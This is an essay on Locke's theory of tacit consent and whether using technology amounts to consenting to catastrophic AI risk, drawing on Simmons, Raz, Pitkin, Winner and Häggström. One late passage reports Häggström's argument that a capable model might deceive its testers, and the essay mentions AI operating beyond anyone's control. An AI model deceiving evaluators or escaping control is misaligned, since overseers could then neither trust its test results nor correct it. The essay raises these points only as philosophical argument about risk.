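# Locke's tacit consent and the catastrophic risks of technological society

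## What Locke meant by tacit consent

Tacit consent is agreement that people give through their actions rather than words. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) used the idea to explain how a person who never promised to obey a government could still owe it obedience. He argued that anyone who owns land in its territory, lodges there or merely travels on its roads agrees by doing so to obey its laws. People in technological societies depend on shared systems of power, medicine, transport and computing at least as much as Locke's traveller depended on the road, and some of those societies are developing AI that could do enormous harm. Could living in such a society and using its benefits signal acceptance of that risk, as Locke thought using a highway signals acceptance of the law?

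Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some of its risks already do documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. One of the uncertain risks is loss of control. As ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it, a system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. Some critics and some builders speak of catastrophic risk, a chance of death or irreversible loss on the scale of whole societies or of humanity. OpenAI, a leading developer, uses the phrase in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which describes its own safety practices.

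### Free people and their governments

Locke rejected the doctrine that God had made people the natural subjects of a monarch. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he insisted that people are "by nature, all free, equal, and independent", and that nobody can fall under another's political power "without his own consent". Without a government, people live in what he called the state of nature, where there is no common judge and each person enforces the moral law for himself. They are free but unsafe, so they agree with one another to form a community that will protect their "property", which for Locke includes life and liberty as well as possessions.

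Each person must agree to join the community, but once it exists, its majority may "act and conclude the rest", meaning decide for everyone. A community that needed every member's agreement on every decision could hardly act, because illness and business would keep people from the assembly and those who came would disagree (§98). Locke therefore requires each person's consent to come under a government, but not to each law it makes.

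Even so, hardly anyone seems to have agreed to join a political society. Locke considered the objection that history records no group of free and equal people meeting to set up a government (§100). He replied that governments are nearly always older than written records, and that Rome and Venice did begin with free men uniting. But a founding agreement in the distant past, even if Rome had one, doesn't explain why anyone now living should obey. Locke himself rejected the easiest answer, that people inherit their parents' allegiance, so each generation has to consent for itself.

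Few people do anything that looks like express consent. Mack (2022), in *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits*, points out that the ordinary subject of William and Mary, whose government Locke defended and served, never signed a contract to join political society or obey its statutes. If consent alone can create the duty to obey, and few people have consented, then almost no government has the authority it claims. Locke did not want that conclusion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Locke's Political Philosophy*, tacit consent was his most obvious way of avoiding it.

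### An estate, a lodging and a road

Express consent raised no puzzle for Locke. A person who declares agreement becomes "a perfect member of that society, a subject of that government" (§119). Mack describes such agreement as explicit, self-conscious and public, the kind that comes with written contracts, witnesses and signatures. Tacit consent depends instead on common understandings and informal signals. Mack warns of a constant danger that someone appealing to tacit consent will treat a person's mere failure to declare anything as evidence of it.

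Locke asked what ought to count as tacit consent, and how far it binds the person who gives it. He answered the first question very broadly. Anyone with "any possessions, or enjoyment, of any part of the dominions" of a government tacitly consents to it. He gave three examples, each with a weaker tie to the place than the last: holding land for oneself and one's heirs for ever, lodging there for only a week, and "barely travelling freely on the highway". He ended the section by extending consent further, to "the very being of any one within the territories of that government".

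Locke uses "enjoyment" in its legal sense of having the use of a thing, as a householder enjoys a right of way. A traveller enjoys a road in this sense by using it, whether or not he likes it.

Locke was more careful about how far tacit consent binds. While a person enjoys any part of a government's territory, he owes obedience to its laws as fully as "any one under it". The law against theft, for example, applies to a week's lodger exactly as it applies to his landlord. But he owes this obedience only "during such enjoyment". On Locke's account, the lodger and the traveller agree to obey the government's laws while they are there. He does not add that they approve of those laws, or that they accept every hazard which the government or their neighbours may create around them. Anyone who wants tacit consent to cover hazards as well needs a further argument.

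Many readers think that Locke made consent too easy to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Obligation* (2007) says that he seems to stretch the notion too far when he treats a person's mere presence as willing submission. Mack points out that if being in a territory is enough, then every government that has ever existed has had the consent of everyone inside its borders, including governments that began in conquest or usurpation. Yet Locke himself held that such governments often rule without consent and so without authority. A defender can answer that in §119 Locke implicitly assumes a lawful government, one that keeps within the limits he sets for all rulers. This is a fair reading of Locke, but it means that a government's lawfulness explains much of the authority that consent was supposed to explain.

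### Why land carries a duty to obey

In §120 Locke supported this claim with an argument about land. Someone who first joins a commonwealth submits both himself and his possessions to its government, including possessions he will later acquire, unless they already belong under another government. He joins to have society secure and regulate property, so it would be "a direct contradiction" to suppose his own land exempt from the society's jurisdiction. The land then stays under the government for as long as the government lasts. Anyone who later gets the land, "by inheritance, purchase, permission, or otherways", must take it "with the condition it is under", which is submission to the government.

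If a field's first owner helped to found the commonwealth, he put the field under the government's jurisdiction and cannot sell it free of that jurisdiction. A buyer must accept this condition or not take the field. A lodger is in a similar position, since he has his room by the permission of an owner who has no room outside the law to offer him. Scholars disagree about whether an heir who accepts the land consents tacitly or expressly. The account fits the traveller less well, because he holds none of the land and only passes between the fields. Locke does not explain how a condition on other people's property comes to bind him, unless "permission, or otherways" is meant to cover his case.

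Mack doubts that the argument establishes Locke's conclusion even for landowners. He argues that people in a state of nature could have appointed a common agent to protect their property and punish those who violated it, without placing the land itself under anyone's jurisdiction. If so, the contradiction Locke saw does not exist.

His other objection is more fundamental, and it applies even if the commonwealth does have jurisdiction over the land. The commonwealth may then set terms for anyone who enters, just as Abe, who owns a house, may tell his guest Bea that she must keep her clothes on if she wants to stay. Abe's ownership justifies the rule, and he doesn't need Bea's agreement to make it. By the same reasoning, the government's right over its territory justifies its demand for obedience, and the resident's consent adds nothing. Mack concludes that Locke has in effect abandoned his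 own thesis, because a right that ancestors created now binds people who had no part in creating it.

That may be too quick. Abe's ownership explains why he may set terms, but it does not fully explain why Bea has to follow them this evening. Her obligation also seems to depend on her having chosen to come in and stay, since her case would look quite different if Abe had locked her in. Locke's argument needs both a prior right to set the terms and an act by which someone takes a thing on those terms. Mack is right, though, that the act cannot replace the right. A passer-by who announced conditions of entry at Abe's door would bind nobody, however many guests walked in. When the reasoning is applied beyond governments, anyone who claims that the users of some good have accepted its terms must likewise show who was entitled to set them.

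### Leaving and belonging

Because the government has direct jurisdiction only over the land, it reaches the landholder only "as he dwells upon, and enjoys" it (§121). His obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment". An owner who has given only tacit consent may sell his estate or give it away, then leave and join another commonwealth, or agree with others to begin a new one *in vacuis locis* (in empty places), anywhere in the world that they find free and unpossessed. He must leave the territory as well as give up the estate, because even a lodger there owes obedience.

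A person who has consented expressly cannot leave in this way. Locke calls him "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain a subject. He can never return to the liberty of the state of nature unless some calamity dissolves the government or a public act ends his membership. Someone who has merely bought a farm may leave because Locke matches the obligation to the act that creates it, and buying a farm is a much weaker sign of allegiance than swearing it.

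David Hume later compared the freedom to leave to that of a passenger who was carried aboard a ship asleep and may jump into the sea. Some scholars, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argue that Locke's theory of property treated Native Americans' hunting grounds as vacant land, so that some of his empty places had people in them. Locke could still suppose that a person might leave one government's authority and, somewhere, be free of all governments. An obligation that ends when the use ends suits a country's laws, which a traveller leaves behind at the border, much better than it suits a danger that crosses borders.

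In §122 Locke says that "living quietly, and enjoying privileges and protection" under a country's laws does not make anyone a member of its society, though a reader of the earlier sections could easily have assumed that it does. He compares the resident to a guest who finds it convenient to stay with another man's family for some time. The guest must follow the rules of the house while he is in it, but he does not become the householder's permanent subject. Similarly, foreigners who spend their whole lives under a government must submit to it "even in conscience", as fully as any native inhabitant, but they do not become members. Only "positive engagement, and express promise and compact" can make them members.

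Locke's terms are easy to confuse here. Everyone in the territory is subject *to* the laws, meaning they owe them obedience, but only a person who has expressly consented is a subject *of* the commonwealth, which for Locke is the same as being a member. By joining, a member, unlike a guest, also "authorizes the society" to make laws for him as the public good requires (§89), and he belongs to the body whose majority decides.

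| | Express consent | Tacit consent |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A declared promise or agreement to join | Owning or using any part of the territory, or simply being in it |
| What it creates | Full membership and a permanent duty to obey | A duty to obey the laws, as strict as a member's, without membership |
| What ends it | The dissolution of the government, or a public act that cuts the member off | Giving up the possession and leaving the territory |

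Read strictly, §122 puts most natives in the same position as the lifelong foreigner, since most of them have never expressly consented either. Some interpreters accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Davis, who distinguishes political society, whose members have all expressly consented, from the legitimate government, whose authority extends to many people who have not. Either way, §122 limits what can be inferred from accepting benefits. On Locke's view, a foreigner who has lived under a country's protection for sixty years has agreed to obey its laws while he stays, but his long residence does not amount to a promise.

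### The Laws of Athens

The idea that staying in a place amounts to agreement was already some two thousand years old by Locke's time. In 399 BCE an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. In Plato's dialogue *Crito*, a friend visits him in prison and urges him to escape. Socrates replies by imagining the Laws of Athens coming to question him. They remind him of what he owes them. His parents married under their rules, his father had him trained in music and gymnastic because they required it, and like every other citizen he has had "a share in every good which we had to give" (51c–d).

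The Laws then argue from the fact that Socrates stayed in Athens. Any Athenian who has come of age, seen the ways of the city and disliked them may take his goods and go where he pleases. Someone who has seen how the city orders justice and still remains "has entered into an implied contract" to do as the Laws command or convince them that the command is unjust (51e–52a). The Laws say that Socrates agreed "in deed, and not in word only" (52d). Apart from military service, he left Athens only once, to see the games, and he had his children there. At his trial he could have proposed banishment as the penalty, but he said he preferred death. Nobody hurried, forced or deceived him into the agreement, and he had seventy years to move to Sparta or Crete, whose governments he often praised.

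This speech appeals to both residence and benefits, which are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on political obligation distinguishes at least four arguments in the dialogue. The first, a precursor of Locke's view, is that long residence shows an agreement. The second is that birth, nurture and education create a debt like a child's to a father. The third is that escaping would be unfair to fellow citizens who bear the burden of obeying. The fourth is that a city cannot survive if private persons cancel the verdicts of its courts. Only the argument from residence concerns consent. The debt for benefits does not depend on agreement, just as a child owes something to a good father without having agreed to be his child.

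Warren (2022), in *Forms of Agreement in Plato's Crito*, goes further and finds the speech inconsistent. The Laws claim at length that Socrates is their child and slave, who must obey regardless of what he thinks of the arrangement. They then treat him as a free party who could have declined it. A slave cannot escape his obligations by moving away from his master, so it is hard to see how both claims can be true. Warren takes this as one reason to doubt that Socrates endorses the speech at all. On his reading, Socrates uses it as oratory to reconcile a distressed friend to his death after better arguments have failed. Other scholars think that Socrates means what the Laws say. The argument from residence can be assessed either way.

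Locke kept that argument but rejected the one from birth, since in his theory nobody is born a subject. He also required far less evidence of agreement. The Laws are addressing an old man who knows the city well, has had decades to leave with his property, and was free to argue back, whereas Locke counts a traveller as consenting merely by being on the road. But the Laws also demand far more than Locke does. The traveller only has to obey the law until he reaches the border, while Socrates has to accept a death sentence he thinks unjust.

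## Rival accounts of what makes an act count as consent

Locke gave examples of consent but did not define it, and whether his traveller has consented to anything depends on what consent is. Unlike Socrates, who had seventy years to think about Athens, the traveller may not be thinking about the government at all.

*Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory* (Layman 2016) shows that Locke's text also supports two different accounts of consent. In §117 Locke writes that free people give their consent "separately in their turns, as each comes to be of age", which sounds like something a person does knowingly on a particular occasion. But when he describes how early families grew into kingdoms (§§75–76), he says that children accepted their father's rule by a "tacit, and scarce avoidable consent", and that fathers became monarchs by "an insensible change". Jeremy Waldron has suggested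 that each child knew what he was agreeing to and missed only the long-term political result. Layman thinks this reading fits the text poorly, because Locke calls the consent itself scarcely avoidable.

Critics since Hume have objected that if Locke requires consent to be informed and voluntary, hardly anyone has a duty to obey. He could instead allow consent that people neither notice nor can avoid, but it is hard to see why such consent should bind them.

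### Consent as a deliberate act

Simmons (1979) gives a strict account of consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. He argues that to consent is to give another person a special right to act where normally only the consenter may act. The consenter does this by expressing an intention to give that right, and takes on a duty not to interfere. Someone who lets a friend manage her money consents in this sense. A promise is mainly meant to put the person who makes it under an obligation. Accepting a risk that other people create looks more like giving permission than making a promise, so this definition suits the question about AI rather well.

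Simmons holds that consent, whether express or tacit, must be intentional, knowing and voluntary. He imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, because they know what he is asking, they have time to object and know when it ends, and objecting is easy and has no terrible consequences. If members could object only by cutting off an arm, their silence would not count as consent.

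Nobody asks Locke's traveller for his consent, and he has no occasion to object. Locke treats him as consenting whatever he intends, and Simmons calls the idea that binding consent can be unintentional "a patent absurdity". The freedom to emigrate does not do much to make staying count as consent, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons argued in later work that people who must give up all their property and leave the country to avoid consenting do not stay by free choice. He concludes that very few citizens of modern states have consented, even tacitly. Stephen Puryear, however, has since defended consent by residence.

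As a reading of Locke, this is well supported by §95 and §117, where each person's own consent is what puts him under a government. But it implies that Locke blundered in §119, since the tacit consent he describes there would bind almost nobody.

Accounts also differ on whether consent must be intentional. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward changes one detail of the boardroom case, so that a member daydreams through the announcement. When the member later learns about the Tuesday meeting, his colleagues might well tell him that he consented by not objecting. Edward finds nothing odd in this, and suggests that to consent, a person need only be responsible for the sign he gives, as the daydreamer is responsible for not listening.

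The example is good, but it gives Locke little support, because the chairman asked a clear question and the daydreamer belonged to a board whose members knew what silence meant. Edward also allows that political obligation might require intentional consent even if a duty to attend a meeting does not.

### Conduct that resembles consent

If so few people have consented, why have so many philosophers thought otherwise? Simmons blames two confusions.

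One distinction is between a sign of consent and a consent-implying act. A sign of consent is an act that, given its context and shared conventions, expresses an intention to consent, such as a woman's nod when her neighbour asks to borrow her ladder. A consent-implying act is related to consent in some other way. For example, if she lends the ladder to everyone who asks, she would probably lend it to a newcomer too, but a newcomer who hasn't asked does not yet have her consent. Another example is an act that would be pointless unless the person were ready to consent, such as lecturing people at length on how foolish they would be to refuse consent to the government.

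Conduct can also create the same duty as consent without being consent. On a common view, someone who joins a baseball game has not agreed to accept the umpire's decisions, but it would still be wrong for him to play and then ignore them. Simmons thinks that Locke's traveller is in this position. Like everyone inside the territory, the traveller cannot avoid benefiting from the rule of law, the police and the army, which may be why Locke finally counted mere presence as enough. It may be wrong to take these benefits and refuse to obey. If so, the duty comes from fairness or gratitude, and Locke was mistaken to call it consent.

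Whether a duty rests on consent or on fairness matters because the two kinds of duty have different limits. People can consent to terms that are worse than fair, but a duty of fairness cannot require more than a fair share. Someone who argues that people must accept the dangers of technology because they benefit from it therefore has to say which kind of duty he means, since the dangers might be much greater than fairness requires people to accept in return for the benefits.

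The other confusion is between consent as an event and consent as an attitude of approval. A tenant who signs a lease while resenting the rent has consented to pay it, but a passer-by who thinks the rent reasonable owes nothing. Simmons uses this distinction against the political theorist John Plamenatz, who held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that voting usually expresses some approval, but that many people vote with little thought and no intention of consenting to anything. By the same reasoning, a survey in which most people said they liked a new technology would not show that they had given anyone permission to do anything.

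### A notice at the park gate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined consent without requiring an intention to take on obligations. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, people consent by any act or omission that they undertake believing that it will change another person's rights or duties, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it this way.

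Raz's example is a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor reads the notice and goes in to enjoy herself, not to acquire duties. For Raz, her entry can still count as consent because she knows what people will take it to mean.

Locke's traveller seems similar to the park visitor, but fewer travellers hold Raz's second belief than one might expect. Most drivers think that the speed limit applies to everyone on the road, whatever anyone believes about it, and not that they make it apply to themselves by driving with a certain belief in mind. The park visitor, too, consents only if she treats the notice as an offer of terms that she accepts by going in. If she reads it as a warning about rules that would bind her anyway, she has learned what the rules are but has not consented to them.

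### "Not unwilling"

The historian of political thought John Dunn objects to reading modern standards into Locke. In *Consent in the political theory of John Locke* (1980), he calls the place of consent in Locke's theory "simple, if frequently misunderstood". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dunn holds that Locke's idea of consent was far broader than ours and included voluntary acquiescence, so it was enough that people be "not unwilling".

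This makes sense of passages that are hard to reconcile with the strict reading. For example, Locke says that people consented to the use of money, although nobody asked them. Similarly, the children in §§75–76 went along with their father's rule without making much of a decision.

Dunn's reading fits §117 less well, because there people consent one by one as they come of age. Simmons also objects, as the encyclopedia reports, that Dunn makes Locke consistent only by making him unconvincing. Both scholars could be right, since Dunn may have correctly described what a seventeenth-century writer meant by "consent" even if it is doubtful that consent in that sense can create a duty. Being not unwilling requires even less than approval does. A man who has never heard of an arrangement is not unwilling to live under it, but that hardly seems a reason to hold him to it.

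### The quality of the government

In a 1965 essay, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin doubted that consent contributes much to Locke's argument. She asked why there should be so much stress on consent "if it is to include everything we do."

As Simmons reconstructs it, Pitkin's argument starts from the familiar problem that, if mere residence counts as consent, a tyrant's subjects have consented too. Yet Locke held that they owe the tyrant no obedience, because a man "cannot, by compact, or his own consent, enslave himself to anyone" (§23). The difference between them and a good ruler's subjects must therefore lie in the government. Pitkin concluded that people owe obedience to a government because it keeps within the limits of its trust. For Locke, natural law sets those limits, and the founders of a state could not have chosen very different ones. On this reading, his theory comes close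 to a hypothetical consent theory, in which a government has authority if reasonable people founding a state would have agreed to it, whether or not anyone did.

Simmons answers by comparing two promises. Suppose a man promises to help a friend commit a murder, and also promises the friend half his yearly income. Only the promise of money binds him, and it does so because he made it, not because giving money away is good. The wickedness of murder prevents the other promise from binding. Consent could work the same way for Locke, so that a duty to obey requires both an act of consent and a decent government.

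This reply shows that Locke did not contradict himself. It also explains why a good government has a claim on the people inside its borders but not on equally reasonable people elsewhere, which is difficult to explain on Pitkin's account. But people can choose whether to make a promise, whereas everyone in a territory consents in Locke's sense simply by being there. Consent therefore never distinguishes residents who must obey from those who need not. Pitkin seems right that only the quality of the government does that.

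*On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent*, a 1989 article, criticises her on different grounds. It finds her version of the idea unclear and argues that a ruler who relies on hypothetical consent must consider what citizens actually want and their right to dissent. Otherwise a government could claim hypothetical consent even when its actual citizens objected.

### Presumptions and fictions

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke the way a lawyer would when deciding what someone agreed to without knowing what he was thinking. He takes tacit consent to be a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. A court may presume that a man who has been missing for many years is dead, until there is evidence that he is alive. Similarly, we may presume that a person who lives under a government has actually consented to it, until there is evidence that he hasn't.

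Locke's wording fits this account, since he asks how far anyone "shall be looked on to have consented" when he has said nothing. A book he admired, by the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, fits it too, as Russell (1986) points out in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*. Pufendorf held that we can sometimes infer consent from the circumstances, provided they "on every side conspire to ground the presumption", but he thought it very hard to put a man under an obligation on "any little hint or symptom of agreement".

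It is hard to say what would rebut the presumption. If a traveller can do it by announcing that he does not consent, then a highwayman can escape the law against robbery in the same way. If no announcement or conduct could defeat the presumption, it is not rebuttable, and the traveller consents whatever he thinks, as in Locke's account. Davis accepts that his version of Locke fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of the duty to obey the law. Because he finds the theory plausible anyway, he concludes that the tests are too strict. Someone who finds the tests reasonable could just as well conclude that the theory is wrong.

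Furner (2010), in *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation*, traces tacit consent to the Roman law idea of a tacit declaration of will. He thinks people do give tacit consent, and give it intentionally. But a declaration of will can be a fiction, as when the law treats someone as having declared something he never willed. Furner argues that philosophers who base political obligation on tacit consent wrongly apply this fiction to consent. Simmons had objected that too few people give tacit consent for it to explain why citizens in general must obey. Furner goes further and calls the theory itself "indefensible".

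### Consent without a consenting act

All these readings except Pitkin's place consent in what individuals do or think. Hoff argues in *Locke and the Nature of Political Authority* that we need not identify any particular act of consent, not even a decision to stay in the country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that consent is implicit when a government works in ways that show it is answerable to its people. Layman quotes her remark that consent also registers through "the structures in which free individuals are housed".

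Locke gives Hoff some support in §22, where he says that freedom in society means living under a legislature that people have set up by consent and that acts according to the trust they have put in it. Layman groups Hoff with Pitkin, but their tests could give different results. A king who respected natural law and answered to nobody might pass Pitkin's test, but he would fail Hoff's.

The obvious objection to Hoff's account is that answerability is a fact about a government, whereas §95 requires a man's "own consent". A citizen of a well-run democracy may vote against every government, protest against its laws and say plainly that she rejects its authority, yet Hoff's account still seems to count her as consenting.

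Layman tries to preserve a role for the individual. He borrows Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who cooperate without having promised each other anything. Each man's consent is part of the rowing itself, not a separate act before it. Layman calls this participatory consent and thinks Locke's best account of politics relies on it. Living in a well-governed place is not enough for this kind of consent, because a person can live there without taking part, like a passenger tied up in the bottom of the boat.

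### Looking for consent in a technological society

On Simmons's account, the members of a technological society would have consented to the catastrophic risks of frontier AI only if, on some occasion, they understood the risk, knew they were being invited to accept it, and could refuse without ruining their lives. His definition doesn't rule out consent to mortal danger, and Ruth Grant argues that Locke's soldiers have given it. But people who buy a phone or see a doctor who uses AI have at most agreed to something else, because doing these things doesn't involve being asked to accept a catastrophic risk.

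Raz's definition would require users to believe that using the technology with this understanding gives its developers permission to endanger them, and that other people see it that way too, but it would not require users to intend to accept the risk. Probably very few users believe anything like this.

On Dunn's reading, the evidence could be much weaker. Calm daily use would count as evidence of consent, and public protest would count against it. It would be hard to distinguish people who tolerate the risk from people who have never heard of it. Davis's account would require circumstances that made real consent likely, together with a recognised way to show that one had not consented. Without that, Furner's complaint would apply, and the public's consent would be a fiction convenient to someone else.

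On Hoff's account, it would matter who decides how much risk to take. Voters can remove a government, but a company answers mainly to its owners and customers, and an AI catastrophe could kill many people who are neither. A defender of implied consent would therefore have to show that public institutions really control what the company does.

Pitkin's reading replaces the question of consent with the question of whether the risk is justified, because it makes the quality of an arrangement decisive. For Locke, that would mean asking whether imposing the risk is compatible with a natural law that requires us to preserve mankind as much as possible. A programmer who uses AI all day and a farmer who has never touched a computer would then be in the same position, because nothing either of them does could determine whether the risk is justified.

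## The argument from technological life to acceptance of AI risk

Some people think the public has already consented to AI by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and nobody made them sign up. In a Vox article, Samuel (2024, *Objection 1*) calls this a common claim and sums it up as "our use is our consent".

Samuel rejects this argument. She argues that by consent we normally mean informed consent, and much of the public doesn't know about AI's downsides. For example, she says AI uses so much energy that companies like Google and Microsoft were going back on their climate pledges. She adds that people also use technology because they fear falling behind without it. She herself uses X, formerly Twitter, because it matters for her work as a journalist. Finally, she argues that even if using a particular AI system counts as consent to that system, it isn't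 consent to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she describes as a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans.

Her point about AGI is her best, because it would hold even if every user were well informed and under no pressure. People who buy this year's car haven't agreed to test next year's. Her contrast between AGI and "narrow" AI, built for one task, has become harder to draw, since the chatbots people ask for grocery lists are general-purpose systems. But customers can be happy with the system they have and still object to a more dangerous successor.

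### A nurse who signed nothing

The claim that use is consent is also weak because it covers only users. A nurse may rely on the power grid to run her ward, on vaccines to protect her and her patients, and on a phone network to learn when she is on call. A catastrophe caused by a frontier AI system could still kill her, even if she uses no AI product and nobody has ever asked her about AI.

Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, describes people in the nurse's position. The buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but a bystander hit by the car does not. Locke's traveller signed nothing either, and Locke still thought he had consented. So a defender who wants the argument to cover the nurse has reason to turn to Locke, and to look at her use of electricity and vaccines instead of AI.

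The alternative is to ask everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They would refuse, but he would at least have sought their consent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger.

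Yet if Altman needed every person's permission, any one of them could stop him. This is the veto problem, and Häggström accepts that such a rule would halt technological progress. He concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this in August 2025. A follower of Locke could solve the veto problem more quickly by arguing that each person has already consented, so AI companies don't need to ask anyone who might refuse. Locke used tacit consent in much the same way for governments.

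### Five premises

At its strongest, the argument might run like this:

1. Enjoying what an order provides can be an act of consent to that order.
2. Drawing on a technological civilization is like enjoying a government's territory in the ways that matter for consent.
3. Residents know, or should know, what this commits them to, and they stay by choice.
4. Their consent goes to someone who is entitled to act on it.
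5. Consent of this kind can cover risks to life as grave as those of frontier AI.

Therefore, those who expose residents to the risks of frontier AI do not wrong them.

The first premise is deliberately weak, since it requires only that enjoyment *can* be consent. The other four describe when it is, and all four must be true of the same conduct. The nurse must do something that amounts to accepting this risk, from these people, knowingly and by choice. It isn't enough that she consents to the hospital's rules by working there, knows about AI from the news, and accepts a risk of death when she has an operation.

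No philosopher seems to have defended the whole argument. Stephen Puryear's defence of consent by residence would support part of it, but most writers on consent to AI risk deny its conclusion. Green discusses scenarios in which AI runs out of control and says that society "certainly does not consent to that". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 polemic, accuses the companies of releasing AI "without our permission or consent" and suggests that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote. It cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% felt more excited than concerned.

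These figures are evidence of unease, but someone who is concerned about AI in daily life might not vote to stop its development. They are also weaker evidence against a Lockean view than they seem, because people can consent to what they dislike, as Simmons's tenant can resent the rent and still consent to it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) takes the opposite approach, working out mathematically which options a society should consent to, given each individual's attitude to them. One of its principles is that an option should not receive society's consent if only a few voters consent to it. This approach requires finding out what the nurse thinks. The Lockean argument doesn't require this, which makes it convenient but also means that nothing she thinks could count against it.

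### Obeying a law and giving up a claim

Even if all of this worked as well for technology as it does for government, the new argument would still differ from Locke's, because it uses consent to show that people have lost a right to complain, while he used it to show that they have a duty to obey.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is mainly about personal data, distinguishes two ways consent can work. It can be a "binding commitment", which creates obligations, or a "permissive gateway", which lets other people do what they otherwise could not. Locke's traveller makes a commitment, whereas a patient who agrees to an operation gives permission. She takes on no duty to obey the surgeon, but she waives her claim against being cut, so an act that would have been an assault no longer wrongs her.

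The nurse would have to waive her claim not to have other people put her life in serious danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It starts from the right to life because it treats this as the core right from which the others derive. If that is correct, her waiver would be among the most serious anyone could give.

Locke's traveller loses nothing comparable. He has to obey the law against theft, but the same law protects him from thieves, and if an innkeeper poisons him, he has as good a complaint as any native. The nurse would take on no new duty, but she would have a weaker complaint against people who endanger her.

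The waiver needs support beyond the duty to obey the law. Suppose that the nurse must obey her country's laws, and that these laws let companies train frontier models. She then has a duty not to sabotage a data centre, but the company may still be wronging her. Similarly, if a law allowed a factory to foul a river, the villagers downstream might have a duty not to wreck the factory, but they could still correctly say that its owner was wronging them.

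Acceptance of a risk may in one respect be easier to establish than a duty to obey, because we often waive small claims through our conduct. Someone who walks onto a crowded dance floor can hardly complain when another dancer bumps into her, although she has promised nothing and need not take orders from anyone. But she has accepted only what usually happens on dance floors, so her choice to dance would not excuse someone who stabbed her. A defender of the argument would therefore have to show that a chance of catastrophe is a usual part of technological life. Wong's idea of implied consent would supply roughly that claim (see "Risks that people already live with").

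Even if residents consent to the risks of AI, their consent doesn't make taking those risks any wiser. Nor does accepting a risk normally excuse carelessness. A patient who accepts the dangers of an anaesthetic, for example, has not accepted a drunk anaesthetist. In the most defensible version of the argument, residents therefore accept only the danger that remains after developers have taken proper care.

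That version gives developers less protection. Häggström argues that companies' pre-release tests cannot establish that a model is safe, because no finite number of tests covers every situation the model may face in use, and because a capable model might deceive its testers. If he is right, companies that rely on such tests to justify a release have not taken proper care, and even a resident who had given this waiver could complain.

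### Citizens of Technopolis

The previous section's rival accounts of consent bear most directly on the premise that enjoyment can be consent. Even Simmons could accept this premise, since he allows that almost any conduct can express an intention to consent in the right setting. The nurse could therefore consent by plugging in a monitor if she meant it as consent and other people understood it that way, but the premise gives no reason to think that she does mean it as consent.

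A defender could support the comparison between technology and territory with the political theorist Langdon Winner's *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). Winner writes that no map shows a country called Technopolis, "yet in many ways we are already its citizens." Its territory consists of the large systems of industry, communication, transport, medicine and warfare that shape people's lives across national borders. People respect the authority of these systems and help run them.

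Winner argues that once technologies become part of everyday life, life would be hard to imagine without them, so they are not merely tools that we pick up when we need them and then put down. Switching off a television set doesn't remove television from a person's life, because people talk about it at work and at school, and many parents use it as a babysitter. The nurse depends on electricity in this way. She uses it far more constantly than Locke's traveller uses the king's highway, so if his slight use was enough for consent, hers should be too.

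A defender could strengthen the comparison with Locke's argument about land, which holds that whoever takes over a field takes it "with the condition it is under". Vaccines and electric power came from societies that tried new things before anyone knew all the dangers, and the nurse benefits from risks that earlier people ran. Perhaps a willingness to go on running such risks is the condition attached to these goods.

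This seems to be the best Lockean case for the second premise, and it would explain why using a phone might be relevant to accepting danger from AI. But Locke's founders put their own land under the government before passing it on. The people building frontier AI did not create the power grid or the vaccines, so it is unclear how they could have attached a condition to either. "What taking a benefit or using money shows" examines whether the comparison holds.

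Winner doesn't help with that, because he isn't trying to show that anyone has consented. He thinks we have become members of this new order "like it or not". Locke denied that living in a country could make someone a member of its society, so he would have been surprised by the idea that using a telephone could.

### Terms revealed after the signing

Winner compares adopting a technology to making an agreement. Societies usually judge a new device on narrow grounds, such as whether it meets a need, works better than the old one or makes a profit. Its wider effects become clear only later, when people call them "side effects". He concludes that in technical matters we keep entering social contracts, "the terms of which are revealed only after the signing."

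Someone defending the third premise might welcome the claim that people signed, but not the rest of the sentence. If people could not have known the terms when they signed, it is hard to see why the terms should bind them. A family that bought a television in 1950 may have agreed to pay for it, but it didn't agree to Americans one day watching seven hours a day.

Winner rejects technological determinism, the idea that technical change drives society while people can only watch, because it ignores the real choices that arise along the way. He instead diagnoses "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, and is puzzled that people sleepwalk so willingly. Edward's daydreaming board member missed the chairman's question through his own fault, and his colleagues could still hold him to the result. A defender of the argument could argue that the residents of Technopolis are like him and *should*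 have known the terms.

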